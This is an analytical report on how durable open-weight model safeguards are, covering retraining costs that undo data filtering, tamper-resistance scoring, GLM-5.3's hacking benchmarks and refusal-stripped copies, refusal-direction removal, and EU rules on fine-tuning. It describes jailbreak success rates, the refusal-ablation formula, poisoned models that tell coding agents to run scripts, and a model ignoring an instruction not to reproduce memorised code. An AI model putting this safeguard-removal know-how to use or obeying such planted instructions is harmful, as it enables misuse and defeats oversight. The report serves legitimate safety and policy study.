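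Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another language model. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this and worked best when combined with filtering. But no combination withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer.

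This weakness matters because many users now give models a search tool. Browsing accounted for nearly all of gpt-oss's gain on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, and filtering would not have prevented that gain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search can also read the source, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when one document contains the answer, but less so when the user needs help combining and understanding many documents.

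### What it costs to restore the knowledge

The retraining experiments in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are Nvidia processors for data centres. At $5 per processor-hour, that is $170, so an attacker could probably repeat them for about $200. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the 17 hours as covering four separate runs and estimate that a single full run needs close to 10 processor-hours, or $50.

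A rough formula for the amount of computing gives nearly the same answer:

operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, this comes to about 13 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions, a rented H100, a slightly older processor, completes about 1.2 exaFLOPs per hour for $4. The retraining would take about 11 hours and cost a little over $40.

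O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the training data to be the larger expense. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good specialist material.

How well this protects a model depends on the subject. Hazardous laboratory knowledge may be hard to find and harder to check. For models that work with protein sequences, most of the relevant data is already in public databases, as Maiwald and colleagues note, so the cost of computing is most of the barrier.

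### Whether larger models cost more to retrain

Each training token takes more computing in a larger model. If the number of tokens needed stays the same, retraining a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing. But larger models learn faster, so they might need fewer tokens.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover the medical capability. But larger models were also trained on more data, so the absolute amount of computation needed could rise even as the share fell. The smaller share therefore does not necessarily mean that filtering gets weaker as models grow.

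Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show this in *DETER*. They also removed medical text, and counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tested an additional defence, suppression, which repeatedly trains the model to get some of the removed documents wrong while its normal training continues.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
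|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

With filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest. As a share of the original training data, the requirement fell by a factor of about 12. But each token took nine times as much computing, so the total computing rose about sevenfold.

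Maiwald and colleagues found a steeper rise. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. A model 20 times as large therefore needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much compute. The larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had also reduced their performance more, so they had more to recover. Restoring the largest model still cost only $47 to $79, even on the measure that took longest to recover.

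To extrapolate to larger models, one can assume that the cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters. If the exponent k is 1, cost grows in proportion to size. The table's figures for filtering alone correspond to a k of about 0.9, and those for the protein models to a k between 1.2 and 1.5. Scaling up from $50 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the cost of retraining a model with a trillion parameters would be about $7,000 if k is 1 and $32,000 if k is 1.3. These estimates are guesses, since none of the models behind the exponents has more than 3 billion parameters. But they suggest that filtering could be a real obstacle for hobbyists who want to retrain the largest open models, though not for a well-funded group.

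Suppression looks more promising in relative terms, because its advantage over filtering grew with model size. It is still weak in absolute terms, because by the same formula, training a one-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens costs about four cents.

Those four cents are hard to compare with the $50 for *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies define recovery differently. A model can learn to predict medical prose before it learns many medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi's larger suppressed models caught up on medical prose, but long afterward they were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, which is closer to what an attacker wants. A claim about the cost of restoring a capability therefore has to specify the test that the restored model passes.

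The amount of capability a filter removes can also be a misleading guide to how hard that capability is to restore. Rathi and Radford's most thorough method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents. It left their largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But restoring that ability took only 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model treated with RMU after training. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject.

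### One score for the whole course of retraining

Many studies test a model only before and after an attack. This treats a safeguard that fails at once the same as one that holds until just before the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead test the model every 100 steps during 500 steps of retraining. At each step t they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × general ability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. General ability is its average score on three ordinary tests. Multiplying the two means that a model can't get a high score by becoming useless. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores:

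TRI = ∫ score(t) dt, from the first step to the last

Suppose two models both keep a general ability of 0.70 throughout. Safety falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in both, but model A loses its safeguard quickly and model B loses it slowly.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Safety of B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
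| Score of A | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Score of B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Both models score 0.21 when tested at the end. To estimate the area, one averages the scores at the two ends of each interval, multiplies by 100 steps and adds up the results, which gives 119 for A and 203 for B. Dividing these areas by 500 steps gives average scores of 0.24 and 0.41. Dahlgren and Muhamed's published scores, from 0.145 to 0.358 for eleven models, must also be averages, since raw areas would be hundreds of times larger.

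Small differences between those scores mean little. A Llama model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and a similar model without a defence scored 0.316. Using a different number of examples per training step changed the second model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models' scores. A model can also get a high safety score simply because it never knew much biology, which may be why Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than the larger Qwen3 4B.

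The integral also understates differences in how much training is needed to unlock a model. In the example, suppose a model becomes worrying once it answers 60% of the dangerous questions correctly, which corresponds to a safety of 0.40. If safety changes evenly between tests, A reaches that point after 75 steps and B after 400. B therefore takes more than five times as much training to unlock, but its integral is only 1.7 times as high.

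A curve of capability against cost avoids this problem. It shows the best result that any tested method achieves for each amount of money spent, so a reader can look up the price of any level of capability. The curve rises almost at once for a model whose only safeguard is refusal training. It rises more gradually for a filtered model, though adding a search tool may lift it at very little cost.

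Measuring effort in dollars also shows how short some tests are. Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500 steps cover at most 8.2 million tokens, which for a model with 8 billion parameters costs little more than a dollar in computing at the prices above. A good score over that range shows only that the model resists an attacker who spends no more than about a dollar.

### Sharing the cost

All these figures are for the first person to restore a capability. Once that person uploads the result, everyone else can download it. If n people use the variant, the average cost is

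cost per user = C / n

If 10,000 people use the result, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo costs $1 per user. In practice, one person usually pays the whole $10,000 and the rest pay nothing. The safeguard holds only until someone pays to undo it and shares the result. If 5,000 people could afford to do this, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of doing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Whoever does it might not intend any harm, and could be a company like the biology start-up in METR's example.

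If a capability takes a lot of effort to restore, that can still protect people for a while, because it delays the first restored variant and gives developers more time to build defences against misuse. A community of hobbyists would also have to repeat the work for each new base model to stay current. Hubs can remove a restored variant, but copies may survive elsewhere, as some of Civitai's banned adapters did. Some attackers who restore a capability will keep the result secret, so others will still have to do all the work themselves.

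People can share training data too, which weakens O'Brien and colleagues' argument that data will be the main expense. A dataset that costs $50,000 to assemble can restore the same knowledge in every later model, so an attacker with a copy pays only for computing. Both groups of researchers seem aware of this risk. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, data and retraining code.

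## GLM-5.3 and its modified copies on Hugging Face

Most open-weight models rely on refusals to prevent misuse, but refusals are easy to remove. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, had weak refusals and was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. Z.ai made it by further training an existing model. Other people soon uploaded copies to Hugging Face with the refusals removed. Several organizations have tested the official release, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether any modified copy is better at hacking than the official release.

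### Two releases from one pretrained model

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both start from the same model, pretrained on general data. Z.ai attributed every gain in GLM-5.3 to more reinforcement learning and new artificial training environments after pretraining, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. eWeek gives the model's size as 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it as 320 billion.

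Accounts also differ on whether Z.ai deliberately trained the model to hack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. But the title of Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes the cyber capabilities as "emergent", a term for skills that appear without direct training. If general programming practice produced much of the skill, a company that fine-tunes a model to write better software could accidentally make it better at hacking. If the skill came from deliberate practice, evaluators can concentrate on variants trained for attacks.

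Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested both models on ExploitBench, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The benchmark has 41 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. The model writes attack code and submits it to a tool, which runs the code and records how far it gets on a five-level scale. Code that lets the attacker run any program they choose earns the full 16 points. Each model had one attempt per task, with up to 300 exchanges. The institute included Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, for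 comparison.

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the middle level or above | Tasks at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |

GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks where GLM-5.2 did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, the chance of all eight differences favouring GLM-5.3 would be 1 in 256, so luck is a poor explanation. However, with only one attempt per task, we can't tell whether GLM-5.3 gained new abilities or succeeds more reliably at tasks GLM-5.2 could already do some of the time.

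The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points in the first test, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working code it wrote for those tasks earned no points. The institute then changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it passes earlier reasoning back to the model. This increased calls to the scoring tool from 19 to 181 and raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.7 points, more than the 5-point difference between the two models. An evaluator who hadn't read the logs could have concluded that Z.ai's extra training had greatly reduced the model's hacking skills.

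On 2 October, the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The finding was sound for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3, another version of the same pretrained model, had been available for about a month and had already made the finding out of date.

### What a laboratory's training run can tell us

Z.ai, a large company with its own research staff and computing budget, trained GLM-5.3. The comparison with GLM-5.2 sets a lower limit on how much further training can add to a pretrained model. It does not estimate what hobbyists' adapters add, which will usually be far less.

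The hardware requirements alone rule out most home users. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 350 gigabytes by eWeek's figure for the model's size, or 160 gigabytes by the lower estimate. A home graphics card holds a small fraction of that. People can rent suitable machines, but few will do so for a casual experiment.

OpenAI's short, specialized training run on gpt-oss barely changed the model's hacking skills, whereas Z.ai expanded its whole reinforcement learning programme. Developers therefore can't rely on a short run to predict what a later, larger one will add.

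A hobbyist who starts from GLM-5.3 gets all of Z.ai's training for nothing and has only to remove the refusals.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

The most alarming assessment is Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) by itself. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known browser vulnerabilities, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

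If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. That 1.5-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is too small to distinguish the models. The total of 410 is ten times 41, which suggests ten attempts at each of 41 ExploitBench tasks. In that case, the 50 successes could have come from as few as five vulnerabilities, and a different set might have separated the models more clearly.

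Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past the official release's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker would face, but it is weaker evidence that Z.ai was careless, because closed developers, unlike Z.ai, can also monitor and ban users, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

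Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills, three days after Z.ai's announcement. *When guardrails go wrong* argues that the makers of closed models are stepping up this lobbying to hamper competitors, and that open models make cyber defence easier. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

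The capability measurements don't depend on trusting Anthropic, though. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was about 8.70, close to the 8.34 that Japan's institute measured. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, got about 9.8 by giving the model three attempts at each task and keeping the best. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai had a reason to advertise a high score and Anthropic to stress the danger, but a Japanese public body had little reason to do either. Anthropic's interest is more of a reason for caution about its interpretation, that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do.

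Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the official release through 13 longer attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. The model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. It had seen the same kind of progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

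Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code recalled from training, which it could compare with the altered version. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Disconnecting a model from the internet does not prevent this, because the answer is partly in the weights.

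ExploitBench may have the same weakness. Its vulnerabilities are public, and so are analyses, fixes and attack code for some of them. Z.ai's extra training could have taught GLM-5.3 to write exploits or exposed it to more material about these flaws. An evaluator could check by repeating the test with V8 vulnerabilities first made public after Z.ai finished training. If GLM-5.3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, memorization would be unlikely to explain its lead.

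Even genuine skill at these tasks is some way from a successful attack. Japan's institute ran V8 on its own, without the sandbox that stops a hijacked browser tab from taking over the computer. Z.ai's other headline result is 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can trigger known flaws. Finding new ones takes much more checking. noze notes that, in the paper introducing CyberGym, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers).

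### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The low end is the delay it measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, and the full range also reflects tests on simulated networks. AISI published this estimate before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for GLM-5.3 based on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

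| Evaluator and test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Anthropic, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 5 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

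The rows don't form a trend. Epoch AI's delay for GLM-5.3 is longer than most of those for GLM-5.2, but the different tests could explain the entire difference. Within AISI's results, the delay depends on the length of the task. One of its simulated networks has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 needed fewer tokens than any other model to reach the seventh step, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh and then stalled. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

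Two features of these tests make the delay look longer than it is for an attacker. AISI did not try to optimize its set-up for the open models, as a determined user would, and it thinks this led it to underestimate them slightly. Evaluators may also switch off closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, as CAISI did when it compared US models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public gets the closed models with the safeguards on, so a criminal whose requests a closed model blocks may find the slightly weaker open model more useful from the day of its release.

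On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at advertised prices, so the same budget buys about two and a half times as many attempts with the open model. For attacks where the only cost of a failed attempt is computing, those extra attempts could make up for a lower success rate.

The delay also changes whenever someone trains an open model further. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and was built from the same pretrained model. Because a better version can follow without a new pretrained model, the UK estimate describes how long defenders had before one particular version caught up.

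### The modified copies

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. That was roughly one in 450 of the models on the site at the time. The number covers every model family and predates GLM-5.3, so it is not a count of that model's copies. It probably includes many repackaged versions of the same few models, and it misses any uploaded without the tags.

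Modified copies of GLM-5.3 soon appeared on Hugging Face. In early October, the site removed one whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still had another copy on the site with its refusals removed, although visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader described a third copy as built for offensive security work and claimed to have tested it by having it write working malware. Modified versions of other developers' models on the site had similar descriptions.

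Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. This rule doesn't clearly cover a model that has only lost its refusals, since its maker may have had no such purpose, but it seems to cover one whose description promises attacks. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left others online, so its actions are the only evidence of how it interprets the policy. A rule that depends on stated purpose is also easy to evade, because an uploader can delete a few words from the description without changing the weights.

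### Removing refusals or adding skill

A name that mentions cyberattacks can mean either of two quite different changes. In the first, the maker only stops the model from refusing. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, and colleagues laid the groundwork for the commonest method in a 2024 paper, which found that a small part of a model's internal machinery determines whether it refuses. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a consistent difference, which can be written as a list of numbers r, scaled to length 1. Editing the weights can remove this signal from the output h of each layer:

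h′ = h − (r · h)r

Here r · h measures how strongly the signal is present. Nothing in this calculation contains information about hacking.

For GLM-5.3, even the gain in compliance may be small. The official release refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. In Anthropic's tests of plainly harmful requests, simple techniques already got the model to answer at least 64% of the time, so removing its refusals could raise that share by at most 36 percentage points. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic's researchers removed the model's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. One uploader claims that a modified copy refuses 7.5% of requests, which would make its refusal removal less thorough than Anthropic's.

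Even a small refusal rate can be a nuisance in long tasks. If an agent needs 50 replies to complete an attack and refuses 2% of the time, it will finish without a refusal in only 36% of runs. But a user can often ask again, so a modified copy mainly saves its users the trouble of repeating requests. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

The second change is to train the model on attacks so that it gets better at them, as Z.ai did with the official version. This could add skills that rephrasing a request would not draw out of the original. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing an attack-trained copy of GLM-5.3 with the official release, or established that any of the copies on Hugging Face received such training. The only evidence is the copies' names, their descriptions and the uploaders' claims. A claim that a copy can write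 working malware proves little by itself, because the original might also do so if asked in the right way.

An evaluator could settle the matter as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in biology, by giving the same tasks to the official release, a copy without refusals and a copy with specialized training. Cost may be one reason this hasn't happened. Japan's institute estimated the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679. At that price, 410 attempts with each of two versions would cost about $13,600. A test of that size would reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 12% to 20%, but not from 12% to 14%. An evaluator would also have to run the modified copies on rented machines, which might cost more.

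### Whether hubs should host them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular program for removing refusals from models, calls the refusals "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing them turns a model "into an answering machine" and does not mean that anyone will use it for harm. He describes the technique accurately, and defenders have uses for such models too. Someone who tests a company's security may need the same attack code as a criminal, and a model that refuses to write it for either of them is no help to the tester.

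Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the distribution of models with their safeguards removed. He grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished models to everyone is different, and calls Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, which sells protection against the attacks in question, called such models "certainly problematic". Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

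Weidmann and Woodward both accept that people who want to remove a model's refusals can do so. They disagree about how many people would misuse a ready-made copy but wouldn't make their own or persuade the original to comply. That group is probably small for GLM-5.3, because the official release already complies readily and anyone able to run a model this large can probably make a simple edit. It could be much larger for small models that refuse more firmly and run on an ordinary computer. Woodward's concern therefore applies more strongly to the thousands of smaller models than to the copies of GLM-5.3 that attracted attention.

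### The dispute over missing attacks

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert argued that this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. In April, however, Lambert conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview was a more nuanced case than those behind earlier alarms about open models.

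The obvious reply is that attribution is slow and difficult. Investigators may need months to work out who attacked a company, and attack code does not usually show which model helped to write it. If n serious attacks have used a model, and investigators publicly link each one to it by a given date with probability d, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If there were 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of attribution, the chance of no public cases would be 36%. With a 30% chance of attribution, it would be less than one in a thousand. Lambert's observation is therefore strong evidence only if investigators can usually identify the model within weeks, and they probably can't when the model runs on an attacker's own computer.

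Misuse of closed models is easier to observe than misuse of open-weight ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious uses of Claude, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could find these cases because the requests went through its own servers, so a tally of known cases will overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that involve closed models.

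The weakness of this reply is that a warning can't be tested if no period without attacks could ever count against it. Lambert's critics would have a stronger case if they predicted something observable even when nobody can identify the model. For example, GLM-5.3's best-documented skill is writing exploits for known flaws, so if many attackers are using such models, the time between the publication of a security fix and the first attack on computers that haven't installed it should shrink. Closed models and better human tools could also shorten that time, so researchers would need to look for a change that coincides with an open release.

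There may also be few attacks to find. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe disputes the assumption that more exploits lead to proportionally more attacks. By that logic, Saxe argues, cheap chatbots that can pass for human should already have caused a flood of online deception. But Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* warns that open models could change the criminal economy profoundly, because most of it isn't held back by any single task and an agent could help with many of them. Using private machines that no AI company monitors, one person could supervise a team of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them. On this view, counts of browser exploits measure the wrong thing, and tests of long attacks, like those by AISI and Irregular, are more informative.

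Lawfare concludes that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing their own and companies' systems. This follows if developers in many countries keep releasing comparable models. It is less persuasive for the months before the first such release, when a delay still gives defenders time to fix flaws.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 or its modified copies. Two more months without such an attribution strengthen Lambert's argument somewhat but don't rule out hidden use. Attackers do run open-weight models; Japan's institute mentions reports of intruders installing them on cloud computers they had taken over.

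The clearest recent harm involving models with their refusals removed was to the people who downloaded them. In late November, the security firm malspark found five supposedly uncensored models on Hugging Face whose files its researchers judged malicious, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two contained a hidden program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. The other three told AI coding agents to download and run a script. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. This is not a count of victims, because 1,946 of those downloads were of the two models with the hidden program, and their uploader added the instruction that launches it only on 26 November.

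## How a release assessment can account for later fine-tuning

An official release can pass a test for dangerous capabilities that a later variant would fail. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can estimate how capable other people's versions of it will become, but few have reported doing so. Guidance from 2025 and 2026 recommends testing for this but is voluntary, and European rules place almost no duties on people who make adapters.

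### What current guidance asks for

Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Developers who follow it sort each planned release into one of three zones. A release is in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable for both the official model and the versions others could make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. Developers then publish the weights without restriction. In the yellow zone they limit or stagger access, and in the red zone they suspend the release. Because nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. The framework gives no figure for how much lower.

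It also covers only general-purpose models close to the frontier, and the red lines it adopts concern hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. They do not cover sexual images of real people, although some of the best-documented harm from adapters involves such images, made with fairly small image models.

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about the safety of 16 widely used or frequently misused model families, ten of language models and six of image or video generators. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model. No developer mentioned releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have run tests without reporting them, and they selected the language models in October 2025, so later practice may be better. They also found no standard procedure for testing tampered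 models. Most research is on fine-tuning, with much less on merging, pruning (deleting some of the parameters) and distillation.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by an international group of researchers, counted at least 12 companies with general safety policies, more than double the number a year earlier. But it calls protections for open-weight models "immature" and cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. An assessment that assumes the official safeguards will last is therefore likely to be wrong.

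### The European threshold for modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce dangers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

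The formula from the retraining studies, operations = 6 × parameters × tokens, shows how high this threshold is. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune used 1/500,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. At the rental price used earlier, $4 for 1.2 exaFLOPs, the fine-tune costs less than $2, and reaching the threshold would cost about $800,000. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, about 70,000 times what the fine-tune used.

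Even serious fine-tuning projects fall far below the threshold. The retraining that restored hazardous biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model originally trained on 550 billion, or about 1/600 of the threshold. One pass through the 14 million problems and solutions in Nvidia's mathematics fine-tune would be about 1/350 of it, if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

The Commission intended this result. It acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may qualify at present, and its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold spares most people who fine-tune models. Those who do qualify need to document only their own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case they take on the full duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August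 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

To cover the 10-million-token fine-tune, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 1/1,500,000 of the computing used to train the original model, and almost everyone who adapts a model for a shop or a school would then become a provider. A computing threshold also can't separate harmful adapters from harmless ones, since an adapter for a classmate's face takes about as much computing to train as one for a breed of cow. The EU's Joint Research Centre has discussed instead measuring how much a model's behaviour changes, either directly or through proxies such as computing and data, and describes how hard it is to decide how much change makes a new model. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg,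 proposes a hybrid legal test in which computing is only one part.

The original developer may have no duty to evaluate dangers either. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about a fourteenth of the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer doesn't have to test it for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designates the model individually. A hub that only hosts an uploaded model isn't its provider. Any assessment of what adapters add to such a model is therefore voluntary, and only the developer and the hub are well placed to do it.

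For models that do have systemic risk, the Commission's reasoning suggests a larger role for the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. One could infer that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though the guidelines don't include that conclusion.

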